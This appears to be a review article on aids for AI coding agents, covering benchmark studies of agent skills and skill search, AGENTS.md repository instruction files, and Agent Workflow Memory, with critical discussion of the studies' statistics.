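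A skill for Vitest, a JavaScript testing tool, raised the pass ratio of GPT-5.4-mini in Codex by 41.3 points but had no significant effect overall. The repository came without its dependencies installed. Without the skill, this agent installed them in only four of the ten tasks and submitted code in the other six without running the project's tests. With the skill, it installed them every time. The other three combinations of model and coding tool had little to gain because they already installed the dependencies in nine or ten of their runs without the skill. Han and colleagues conclude that a skill's usefulness is the difference between what an agent does with it and what the same agent does without it.

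Their best-documented harmful case involves a skill containing templates for GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and deployments automatically. The task was to add four workflow files at named paths in a folder called `ci/`. Without the skill, Claude Code running Haiku 4.5 put the files there and passed all 16 checks. The skill has a template for this kind of workflow, and the template's first line places the file in `.github/workflows/`, the folder from which GitHub runs a repository's own workflows. With the skill, the agent copied the template, including its location. It put the files in `.github/workflows/ci/` and changed a reference inside them to match. Because the files were not in `ci/`, 14 of the 16 checks failed.

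The same agent misplaced files on two more of the skill's ten tasks, and the three failures account for its entire loss of 22.8 points. In the other three combinations, the skill changed the score by about two points at most. Han and colleagues advise skill authors to write general guidance instead of templates with fixed paths. General guidance would have prevented this failure, but the task stated the right folder, and the other three combinations handled the same template.

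In 118 pairs, the run with the skill scored at least 50 points lower than the run without it. In 39 of these, the tests reported the skill run's output as missing or in the wrong place. Han and colleagues add that they never saw this in the matching run without the skill. Choosing pairs by this score gap made that almost certain, because a run with missing output scores close to zero, and the skill run could not then score 50 points lower.

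Only one of the two skills labelled harmful did serious damage. It covers asyncio, Python's library for handling many waiting operations at once, and it lowered the pass ratio from 83.2% to 66.2%. The loss was between 16 and 19 points in all four combinations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Han and colleagues attribute it to broad, poorly matched guidance but caution that the scores do not establish why it happened. The other skill, for building Grafana monitoring dashboards, lowered the ratio by 3.0 points.

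A skill's effect in one combination is a poor guide to its effect in another. Across pairs of combinations, the correlation between the skills' effects ranges from −0.11 to 0.21. Even with the same model, Kimi-K2.6, 40 skills help in either Codex or Claude Code and hurt in the other. Han and colleagues take this to mean that a skill's usefulness depends on the agent, and the Vitest case shows that it can. However, they ran each condition only once, and most of the true effects may be close to zero. Random variation alone would then produce low correlations and many such reversals.

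### Searching a large collection

Liu and colleagues studied what happens when no one has picked the right skill in advance. They gathered 34,198 skills from two public directories, keeping only permissively licensed ones and removing duplicates and files without a name or description. They took their tasks from SkillsBench, which has curated skills for each task, so they could mix those skills into the collection and check whether a search found them.

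The search tools used three methods. Keyword search ranks skills by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Semantic search turns the query and each skill's description into lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings, and ranks skills by how close their numbers are to the query's. Hybrid search merges the two rankings by adding a score from each, which by default is 0.5 / (60 + rank). A skill that comes second on both lists scores 0.0161, slightly more than one that comes first on one list and fifth on the other (0.0159).

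Direct search uses the task description as its only query. In agent-led search, Claude Opus 4.6 splits the task into parts, writes its own queries, looks at the results and searches again with different wording. Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of a task's curated skills that appear among the first three, five or ten results.

| Search method | First 3 | First 5 | First 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
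| Direct, semantic | 38.1% | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Agent-led, keyword | 24.1% | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| Agent-led, semantic | 56.8% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Agent-led, hybrid, names and descriptions only | 57.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Agent-led, hybrid, with the skills' full text | 57.3% | 65.5% | 68.3% |

Keyword search did badly even when the agent could reword its queries. Zhang and colleagues' keyword search had done far better, but its queries were made from a skill's own metadata, and someone with a task seldom uses the same words as the person who wrote the skill.

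Searching the full text added little, perhaps partly because the body of a skill carried only 5% of the weight in the semantic score. Liu and colleagues chose that weight by testing several values on queries made from the same tasks, so the 65.5% recall may be slightly too high. Recall can also understate how well the search works, because it counts only the curated skills as correct, and someone else's skill on the same subject might work just as well.

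### From a supplied skill to a search

Liu and colleagues ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times each under six conditions to see where the benefit of skills disappears. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and each row's change from the row above, in percentage points.

| Condition | What the agent gets | Pass rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced loading | The curated skills and an order to load them all | 55.4% | |
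| Free choice | The curated skills, to open or ignore | 51.2% | −4.2 |
| Added distractors | The curated skills and some others, five in total | 43.5% | −7.7 |
| Search, curated skills in the pool | Five skills that the agent finds itself | 40.1% | −3.4 |
| Search, curated skills removed | Five skills that the agent finds itself | 38.4% | −1.7 |
| No skills | Only the task | 35.4% | −3.0 |

Forced loading raised Claude's score by 20 points, but the gain fell to 3 points when Claude had to search a collection without the curated skills. Most of the loss, 11.9 points, occurred while the curated skills were still in the agent's own folder. A handful of distractors caused the largest part of the loss. Liu and colleagues had picked them by agent-led search for the task in question, so they looked relevant.

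Removing the curated skills from the pool lowered Claude's pass rate by only 1.7 points, to 38.4%, but Claude also read skills less often. It opened one in 44% of runs when the pool included the curated skills and in 16% when it didn't. Because Claude read no skill in most of the runs behind the 38.4% pass rate, we can infer little from it about how useful the public skills would have been.

Two weaker models opened skills more readily and lost more at this step. Kimi K2.5 fell from 33.5% to 19.8%, and Qwen3.5 from 26.7% to 19.7%. Both ended below their scores without skills, which were 21.8% and 20.5%. With 252 runs per condition, these shortfalls amount to about five runs for Kimi and two for Qwen. That is too few to support what Liu and colleagues infer, that irrelevant skills can actively mislead an agent and that stronger models are better at ignoring them. Claude's gain of 3 points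 is about eight runs and could also be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that skills from the open collection made little difference to any of the three models.

### Adapting a skill before using it

A skill that fits only partly might still help if the agent rewrites it first. Liu and colleagues had the agent read the task and the skills it had found, attempt the task, and judge which parts of the skills had been useful. The agent then wrote a new set of skills for that task and used them in a separate attempt. It never saw the real checks, so it had to judge for itself whether the first attempt had worked.

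They also tried this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark of 89 command-line tasks that has no curated skills. The table shows pass rates for all three models.

| Tasks and pool | Model | No skills | Skills as found | Skills adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, curated skills in the pool | Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 21.8% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| | Qwen3.5 | 20.5% | 26.7% | 30.8% |
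| SkillsBench, curated skills removed | Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 38.4% | 37.9% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 21.8% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| | Qwen3.5 | 20.5% | 19.7% | 21.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7% | 61.4% | 65.5% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 46.6% | 50.6% | 56.2% |
| | Qwen3.5 | 44.7% | 44.2% | 49.1% |

Adaptation can help because the useful material is often scattered across skills. One Terminal-Bench task involves splitting a neural network's weights across several processors. The agent found two relevant skills but opened only one, which explained how to divide the weights but not how to pass training signals between processors. Its program failed whenever it ran on more than one processor. When the agent adapted the skills, it took the missing technique from the second skill, combined it with the first skill's material in a new document, and passed all the tests.

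Agents were also more likely to open the skills they had adapted. On SkillsBench with the curated skills in the pool, Claude opened a skill in 72% of runs after adaptation, up from 44%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better descriptions or from a folder with less irrelevant material.

When the curated skills were missing, adaptation didn't help Claude and helped the other two models only a little. To explain this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well the skills found for each task covered what it needed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was at least 3.83 for every model on Terminal-Bench and on SkillsBench with the curated skills in the pool, and at most 3.49 without them. They conclude that the benefit of adaptation depends on the quality of the skills the agent has found, and that adaptation doesn't create new knowledge. Kimi was an exception, losing 6.8 points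 when it adapted the better-rated skills and gaining 3.3 when it adapted the worse-rated ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that it misjudged which of the better-rated skills were useful.

Some of the gain might come from the practice attempt itself, since an agent that has already tried a task knows more about it. Claude got no benefit from the same practice without the curated skills, which is evidence against this. Terminal-Bench could still be different, and a fair test would let an agent with no skills practise and take notes too. Practice also adds a full attempt to every task, and the agent produces something closer to notes on one job than to a procedure for a class of jobs.

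A method that needs less computation improves each skill once, without tailoring it to a particular task. The agent invents requests that the skill might serve, tries them with and without it, and rewrites the skill based on its own assessment of the results. This raised Claude's score from 61.4% to 63.3% on Terminal-Bench and from 40.1% to 42.0% on SkillsBench with the curated skills in the pool. Without the curated skills, Claude lost a point and Qwen gained almost five, more than Qwen gained from adapting the skills to the task.

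### The dispute over discovery

Li and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from their own SkillsBench runs that "skill discovery is usually not the bottleneck," and pointed to the failures that occur after the agent has opened a skill.

An agent can lose track of a skill it has read. *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) reports a code-auditing experiment that varied only the amount of text surrounding the same task and its 24 checks. Codex with GPT-5.4-mini passed eight of ten runs with about 11,000 characters of context and three of ten with about 299,000 characters of relevant material. The drop is large, though each condition had only ten runs.

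The evidence that agents find their skills is weaker. Li and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the agent opened at least one of the task's skills. Even by this generous measure, the share was as low as 46.4%, and in half of their 18 combinations, agents opened none in more than 30% of runs. Liu and colleagues also measured how often the agent opened every curated skill for the task. When it could choose freely, Claude Opus 4.6 opened at least one in 62% of runs and all of them in 49%. When distractors were present, it opened all of them in only 31%.

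The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a task has three skills and the agent has an independent 70% chance of opening each. It will open at least one in 97% of runs and all three in 34%. On the flood task described earlier, an agent that opened only one of the three skills would count as having found a skill but would still lack two parts of the procedure. In the revised SkillsBench, 64 of the 87 tasks come with more than one skill.

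Requiring every skill is too strict, however, because some tasks may not need them all, and an agent can be right to open none. In Li and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code opened no skill in 83 runs. By subtraction, it passed about 55% of these, compared with 43.0% overall when it had no skills. It probably skipped the skills on tasks it could already do.

Forcing the agent to load every skill is a more direct test because it shows how much the agent would gain from opening them all. Compared with letting the agent choose, forced loading raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 4.2 points and Qwen3.5's by 9.6, and lowered Kimi K2.5's by 0.4. Claude still failed 44.6% of its attempts with every skill loaded. Li and colleagues are therefore right about most failures when an agent's folder holds only the skills for the task, though less so for Qwen.

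Their claim does not extend to an agent with many other skills installed. In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) took SkillsBench tasks on which a skill had helped Claude Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.6 by at least 4 points, and placed those skills in increasingly large libraries. The pass rate fell by 8 points with 52 skills, 14 with 102 and 21 with 202. The loss on ordinary tasks would be smaller, since Song and Wei selected tasks on which skills help.

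Song and Wei attribute 14 of the 21 points to the agent choosing different skills and 7 to the longer list of descriptions in its context window. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −13 to +25 points, so their data can't show that the extra text is harmless. The change in behaviour is much clearer; agents opened the helpful skills and nothing else in 88.0% of runs when only those were installed, but in 52.6% of runs with 202 skills installed.

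Similar descriptions caused some of these failures. On a task about counting coins in a Mario video, the agent opened a skill called video-frame-extraction instead of the helpful one in all 26 runs. But with the largest library, agents opened a wrong skill in only about 9% of runs and opened no skill in 38.5%. Removing skills with similar descriptions would therefore not be enough unless it also made agents more likely to open the right one.

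## AGENTS.md: standing instructions for a code repository

An agent has to choose a skill to benefit from it, and it often chooses badly or not at all. Repository instruction files avoid this problem because the harness always loads them in full. But the agent then also gets instructions it doesn't need for the task, and it tends to follow them anyway.

### What the files contain and how they load

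An AGENTS.md file is plain text with no required fields. Here is an invented example:

```
# Payments service
The web API is in src/api and the background jobs are in src/jobs.

- Install dependencies with uv, not pip.
- Test only the files you changed. The full suite takes 25 minutes.
- Write a test for every new function.
- Add a line to CHANGELOG.md for any change that users will notice.
```

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 repositories and classified a sample of 332 by hand. Of the sampled files, 75.9% cover testing, 70.8% how to write code, 68.1% the architecture, 65.1% the development process (such as the use of Git), and 63.0% build commands. Only 14.8% cover security and 14.5% performance. Developers tend to add to the files without removing much. The median change to a CLAUDE.md file adds 57 words, while median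 deletions stay below 15 words for every type of file.

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular and active repositories in October 2026 and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them. The median project had 818 words of instructions, and about half of the projects had a rule about verifying work before declaring it done. At least 15.8% of the instruction sets show traces of an `/init` command, which has the agent inspect the repository and draft the file.

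*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes how the harness keeps the file's text in the prompt throughout the agent's work. The text is 818 words, or roughly 1,100 tokens, which is about as long as the descriptions of eleven skills.

Automatic loading can still fail. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md file. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that adding a private CLAUDE.local.md file to a project that relies on AGENTS.md stops Claude Code from reading the shared instructions, without notifying the developer.

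### The ETH Zurich study

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help agents complete real programming tasks. They used SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of 300 GitHub issues from 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file of its own, so the team built a second set, now called CTXBENCH, from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written one.

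CTXBENCH has 138 tasks, selected from 5,694 pull requests (proposed code changes). Many of the requests were vague and came without tests, so a language model wrote a detailed description and tests for each task. The researchers then edited the tests for 25 tasks by hand because those tests demanded details missing from the descriptions. When the researchers rewrote SWE-bench descriptions in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate without an instruction file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%. An instruction file may therefore help less with descriptions this detailed than with a typical GitHub issue.

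Each agent attempted each task once without an instruction file, once with a file it had generated using its recommended `/init` command and, on CTXBENCH, once with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the agent's code passed all the tests.

| Tasks | Instruction file | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
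| SWE-bench Lite | None | 59.9% | 56.6% | 47.7% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| | Model-written | 58.7% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 32.4% | 48.3% |
| CTXBENCH | None | 73.2% | 65.2% | 54.3% | 45.7% | 59.6% |
| | Model-written | 65.2% | 68.1% | 50.7% | 47.1% | 57.8% |
| | Developers' | 70.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 53.6% | 62.0% |

Model-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and about 2 points on CTXBENCH, though neither change was statistically significant. They raised the average cost of a task by 20% and 23%, respectively. Developer-written files raised success by 2.4 points and cost by about 19%. Most of the gain in success came from Qwen, the weakest model, while the other three agents gained an average of 0.5 points.

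The abstract of the paper's February 2026 version made a stronger claim, that context files (its term for instruction files) "tend to *reduce* task success rates," although the same version reported a small gain from developers' files. The current version adds significance tests, which don't support a general claim of harm. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (October 2026) still repeats the earlier claim that the files generally reduced success.

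### What the p-values show

Comparing developers' files with no file gives p = 0.21, which means that if the files had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five. The files could still be useful, because the 95% interval calculated from the p-value is roughly −1 to +6 points, and many developers would welcome a gain of 6 points.

Developers' files also beat model-written ones by about 4 points (p = 0.038), which gives some reason to prefer a developer's file. It does not show that a developer's file is better than none, because part of the difference comes from model-written files scoring below the no-file baseline.

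The evidence for that preference is also fairly weak. The study compared success rates four times, and if none of the files had an effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 20%. The developers' files come from only 12 projects, so the result may not hold for other projects' files.

The increase in cost is much better established. For model-written files, p < 0.00001 on SWE-bench Lite and p = 0.00064 on CTXBENCH. For developer-written files, p = 0.0126.

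### Instructions that agents follow but don't need

The trajectories show that agents used the tools their files named, so the small effect on success can't be explained by agents ignoring the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Agents used project-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file named them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise.

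With an instruction file, agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. This extra work made the tasks more expensive without clearly improving results. GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens (the text a model generates while thinking) when it had a developer-written file than when it had none. Gloaguen and colleagues take this as a sign that unnecessary requirements make a task harder. The increase may also mean that the model had more instructions to consider.

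Instruction files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before it first opened or edited a file that the real fix had changed. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had an overview of the code, as did nearly all the files written by three of the four models. These overviews were meant to save work by showing the agent where to look. GPT-5.1 mini even spent extra steps finding and rereading the instruction file, which was already in its context window.

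Model-written files probably also repeat what the agent can find elsewhere in the project. When the researchers deleted the project's other documentation, model-written files improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than developers' files. The researchers left Claude Code out of this test because of its cost. A model-written file may therefore be useful in a project that has almost no documentation.

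To find out which content matters, the team removed one kind of content at a time from model-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Removing the testing instructions cut costs by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. Without the overviews, success on CTXBENCH fell from 68.1% to 62.3%. This drop could easily be chance (p = 0.15), but it gives little reason to think overviews are worthless.

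The paper recommends leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to minimal requirements, such as the tools a project uses. In the example file, this would mean keeping the line about uv and removing the description of the folders. The advice is reasonable for controlling costs, and agents clearly follow instructions about tools. However, the study did not test a minimal file, and removing the tooling section from generated files had no significant effect on success.

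### Changing how the agent gets the instructions

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026), a smaller study, tested whether the way an agent receives instructions matters. Khatri ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python projects. The agents had either no instructions, the full AGENTS.md text in the prompt, or a folder of topic pages with a hint to consult them when needed. The last condition resembles how agents load skills.

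| Instructions | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| AGENTS.md always in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic pages to read on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Three runs per task in each condition gave 288 usable results. None of the differences is statistically significant, but the study could reliably detect only very large effects. Khatri calculates that it had a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point difference, and that detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The comparison between the two ways of supplying instructions is also imperfect because the content differed. For two of the projects, the topic pages contained roughly 10 and 18 times as many words as the AGENTS.md file.

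Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few tests and found that none had failed because of a missing fact about the project. In one task, the agent's code had to refresh a login token before it expired, but instead it retried after a request failed. An AGENTS.md file with general project rules would not have corrected that design choice. This finding fits the ETH result but rests on only four tasks.

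The instructions did seem to change how Claude worked on one project, opshin, whose AGENTS.md file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without instructions, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times with the topic page, which had the same content. The average time per attempt fell from 2,689 seconds without instructions to 2,066 with the file and 2,032 with the topic page. This result is exploratory and comes from only a handful of tasks, and Codex showed no similar saving. It does suggest why instruction files can either increase or reduce an agent's work, since some tell it to test everything and others tell it to avoid a slow test suite.

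### An earlier study found savings

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues reported in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (January 2026) that the files made an agent more efficient. They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small pull requests from 10 projects, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell by 28.6%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and median output tokens fell by 16.6%.

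This does not conflict with the ETH findings on success, because Lulla and colleagues did not measure whether the code was correct. They checked 50 outputs by hand, but only to make sure the agent had made a real attempt at the task.

The two studies appear to disagree about cost, partly because they measured it differently. Output tokens are a small part of what an agent processes. In the January study, the median number of input tokens rose by 3.4% with the file, and the median total rose by 1.3%. The ETH team measured the full price of each task, including input. The tasks differed too. Lulla and colleagues accepted only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files, while the real fixes in CTXBENCH averaged 119 lines and reached 1,973. Lulla's team also selected AGENTS.md files that covered coding conventions, architecture and the project's purpose.

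These differences may not be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 produced more reasoning tokens with developers' files in the ETH study, while the closely related GPT-5.2-Codex produced less output in the January study. The files in the two studies may have required different amounts of work, as the opshin case suggests, but neither study tested this.

Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagreed because each tested a single family of agents, and the tasks that are borderline for one family may not be borderline for another. This can't be the main explanation, because the ETH study tested agents from three companies. Khatri wrongly states that it tested only Claude.

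### Conventions that tests don't measure

Many developers would object that they write AGENTS.md to make the agent's code follow the project's conventions, not to help the agent fix bugs. A study that counts passing tests will miss most of that benefit. An agent could always follow the example file's rule about CHANGELOG.md without changing any test result.

The objection is largely right. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) describe a patch for Django, a Python web framework, that passed the full test suite but broke a project rule about how to write true-or-false checks in tests. They turned 823 such rules from 12 projects into automatic checks and applied them to agents' work on 500 tasks. The agents got either the web address of the project's guidelines, with an instruction to read them, or a local file listing the rules.

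| Harness | Measure | Web address | Local file |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Applicable rules followed | 55.7% | 64.4% |
| | Tasks solved | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| OpenHands | Applicable rules followed | 58.2% | 67.0% |
| | Tasks solved | 83.9% | 83.1% |

With the local file, agents followed nearly 9 percentage points more of the rules but solved about as many tasks, so a benchmark based only on tests would have shown no benefit. Much of the improvement probably came from agents reading the rules at all, since they opened the local file in 91.6% of runs but retrieved text from the online guidelines in only 12.6%. This favours loading important rules automatically, although the local file listed exactly the rules that the researchers checked, so it was more focused than an ordinary AGENTS.md.

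The gains were largest for rules that agents would not have followed without being told. In mini-SWE-agent, compliance with rules about Git and commit messages rose from 59.9% to 87.0%. Compliance with rules about language style barely changed, from 84.0% to 85.1%, because the models already wrote code in the usual style.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 121 tasks in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*. Their system uses a language model to extract a project's rules and checks them against evidence in the code and documentation. In one run without this guidance, an agent's change to Jinja, a Python template library, passed all 171 functional checks but lacked the changelog entry that the project requires. With the guidance, agents met more of the projects' contribution requirements, a relative increase of 32% to 45% depending on the model,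 but their success on the functional tests did not change significantly. Model-written instructions can therefore be useful when they state verified requirements instead of summarizing the project.

Writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that agents will follow it. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined 6,541 agent commits in 268 real projects. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. The study didn't compare these commits with ones made without the files, so it can't show how often the agents would have done the same thing anyway.

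*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that developers may not notice when an agent misses an instruction in AGENTS.md unless they have separate automatic checks. According to *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), vendors' own guides treat these files as advice. For rules that an agent must not break, the guides recommend hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs automatically at set points. A project that requires changelog entries, for example, can state the rule in AGENTS.md and also reject any change that lacks one.

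## Agent Workflow Memory: routines drawn from an agent's own runs

Agent Workflow Memory, a method from 2024, uses a language model to turn records of an agent's finished runs into reusable routines for websites. These records include information the model lacked before the run, such as which menu holds a setting or which button does nothing. A model that writes a skill before attempting a task can use only what it already knows, and in SkillsBench such skills did not help. Agent Workflow Memory's routines raised scores on the benchmarks of the time, but their quality depends on the runs they come from, and they can stop working when a website changes.

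### Two predecessors from 2023

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent write a note after each failed attempt at a task and read it before trying again. In one task from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. The agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. It succeeded on the second attempt, though that note would not help in another room. Over repeated attempts, with up to three notes in memory, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks.

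In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) looked for lessons that would carry over to new tasks. They had GPT-4 compare a failed run with a successful one at the same task, or look for good practices shared by several successful runs. GPT-4 could add, edit, upvote or downvote lessons. Even a successful run can suggest a bad lesson, so each new lesson started with a score of two and was deleted if the score fell to zero.

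On new tasks, the agent received the whole list of lessons and the most similar successful runs. Its success rate rose from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld and from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require searching Wikipedia. General lessons alone were more useful than concrete past runs alone for answering HotpotQA's questions (36% against 31%), but less useful for ALFWorld's chores, which need an exact series of actions (50% against 55%). When GPT-4 also saw the agent's notes on its failures, the HotpotQA score was only 29%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that made-up explanations in some of the notes misled GPT-4.

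### From one run to a reusable workflow

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) kept the agent's actions but generalized them. Their method starts with a set of successful runs on one website, each consisting of the user's instruction and the agent's observations and actions. A language model looks for sequences of at least two actions that recur across tasks, replaces task-specific details with placeholders, and describes what each sequence achieves. These workflows go into the agent's instructions for later tasks on the same website.

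The table follows one routine through this process. The first task, buying dry cat food on Amazon, comes from Wang and colleagues. The steps are simplified, and the second task, finding the best-reviewed HDMI cable, is invented.

| First run: buy dry cat food | Workflow: search for a product and sort the results | Second run: find the best-reviewed HDMI cable |
|---|---|---|
| Type "dry cat food" in the search box | Type {product-name} in the search box | Type "HDMI cable" in the search box |
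| Click "Go" | Click "Go" | Click "Go" |
| Open the "Sort by" menu | Open the "Sort by" menu | Open the "Sort by" menu |
| Choose "Price: low to high" | Choose {sort-option} | Choose "Customer reviews" |
| Add the first product to the basket and pay | | Read the name of the first product |

The workflow leaves out the payment because it covers only steps that many tasks share. A workflow for the whole purchase would be less useful for the second task, which doesn't involve buying anything. Short workflows can also become parts of longer ones. On a map website, an agent first learned to find a place by its name, then used those steps in a task that required a zip code, and stored the longer sequence as a second workflow.

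The agent reads a workflow as text and does not have to follow it. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that Reflexion, ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory all have a language model decide each step. This costs more than running a fixed program, but it lets the agent respond to what is on the current web page.

Wang and colleagues also tried turning workflows into functions that perform all their steps in one call, but agents called them in only 18.5% of tasks. The functions could also fail on pages that respond to each action. For example, when a user types "New York" on a flight-booking site, the site often offers a list of nearby airports. The agent can't choose from that list because it doesn't see the list until the function has finished its fixed series of actions.

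The method has an offline and an online version. Offline, the model extracts workflows from existing examples, such as runs recorded by people, and the agent uses the same workflows throughout the test. Online, the agent starts with no workflows and works through the test tasks in order. After each task, a language model judges whether the run succeeded. The method extracts workflows from runs judged successful and adds them to the agent's memory for the next task.

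### The original results

WebArena has 812 tasks on five working websites, including an online shop, a forum and a map. It supplies no example runs, so Wang and colleagues used the online version, with GPT-4. The agent completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for BrowserGym, the best published agent that used no human-written guidance for these sites. An agent with 14 workflows written by human experts completed 33.0%. The workflow agent received only a simplified outline of each page, while BrowserGym also read the HTML code. With only the outline, BrowserGym completed 15.0%.

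Wang and colleagues ran a test with only one task from each WebArena template, because many tasks share a template and a workflow might help only with near-copies of the task it came from. The agent with workflows completed 33.2% of these tasks, compared with 20.5% for BrowserGym with the page outline.

In Mind2Web, agents are tested on recorded tasks and predict one action at a time. With GPT-4 and offline workflows, the share of steps with the right action on the right page element rose from 36.2% to 45.1%. The share of tasks with every step correct rose only from 2.0% to 4.8%. The baseline also presented pages in a different format, which may explain part of the gain. In a closer comparison using GPT-3.5, replacing complete example runs with workflows in the same format raised the share of correct steps from 30.6% to 34.6%.

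It is unclear how much the abstraction helps. Wang and colleagues also tested a simple rule that removed duplicate runs and invalid actions but otherwise kept runs whole, with their original values. On WebArena, the agent scored 35.6% with these runs and 35.5% with abstract workflows, though it needed slightly more steps with the runs. On Mind2Web, step success was 1.7 points higher with abstract workflows. Most of the benefit on WebArena therefore seems to come from seeing earlier successful runs on the same site, whether or not a model has generalized them.

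### When the judge is wrong

In the online version, if the judge wrongly accepts a failed run, the method can store a mistaken routine and supply it for every later task on that website. The published procedure only adds workflows and has nothing like ExpeL's downvotes. Wrongly rejecting a successful run is less serious, since a later run may supply the same routine.

The number of failed runs the judge accepts depends on the agent's success rate as well as the judge's accuracy. Suppose an agent completes 35% of its tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of successful runs and 15% of failed ones. Out of 100 runs, the judge would accept about 31 successful runs and 10 failed ones, so nearly a quarter of the accepted runs would be failures. If the agent completed 80% of its tasks, the same judge would accept 72 successful runs and three failed ones. The workflows an agent draws from its own runs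 are therefore least reliable on the tasks it fails most often, where it most needs help.

Shinn and colleagues had already found that false passes can lower an agent's performance. Their Reflexion agent judged its code by running tests it had written itself. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, 16.3% were wrong, and the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. A false pass in workflow memory can affect many later tasks, not just a single problem as in Reflexion.

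Such errors seem to have done only modest harm on Mind2Web. On familiar websites, online workflows gave 43.6% step success, compared with 45.1% for offline ones. Wang and colleagues name incorrect workflows as one disadvantage of the online version. On websites from unfamiliar fields, the online version did better, with 35.5% against 32.6%, because its workflows came from the sites it was working on.

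### When the website changes

A workflow from a successful run can still fail later. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with 355 tasks on self-hosted GitLab (software projects), Magento (online shops) and WordPress (publishing). It compared Agent Workflow Memory with three methods that produce code. ASI writes Python functions from successful runs, SkillWeaver explores a site and writes functions for what it finds, and WALT turns a site's own features into tools with defined inputs.

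Each method learned on an old version of the site. Chen and colleagues then changed the site in three ways, keeping the tasks, the data and the required features the same.

The redesign upgraded GitLab from version 12.0.0 to 16.0.6 and Magento from 1.9.3 to 2.4.6, and gave WordPress a different theme. Menus, page addresses and buttons moved.

The altered page details were fonts, spacing, button styles, and the hidden names and tags that a program uses to locate page elements.

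*A pop-up.* A window covered the page and blocked every click until the agent dismissed it. It appeared once per task.

The table shows the success rates, averaged over three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5). The last column is the mean of the four methods.

| Site | Further change | Agent Workflow Memory | ASI | SkillWeaver | WALT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | None | 50.1% | 53.7% | 35.1% | 46.8% | 46.4% |
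| Old | Altered details | 43.4% | 48.8% | 28.8% | 43.5% | 41.1% |
| Old | Pop-up | 22.5% | 24.4% | 15.6% | 25.5% | 22.0% |
| Redesigned | None | 41.3% | 41.8% | 17.8% | 41.2% | 35.5% |
| Redesigned | Altered details | 37.7% | 33.2% | 13.9% | 32.7% | 29.4% |
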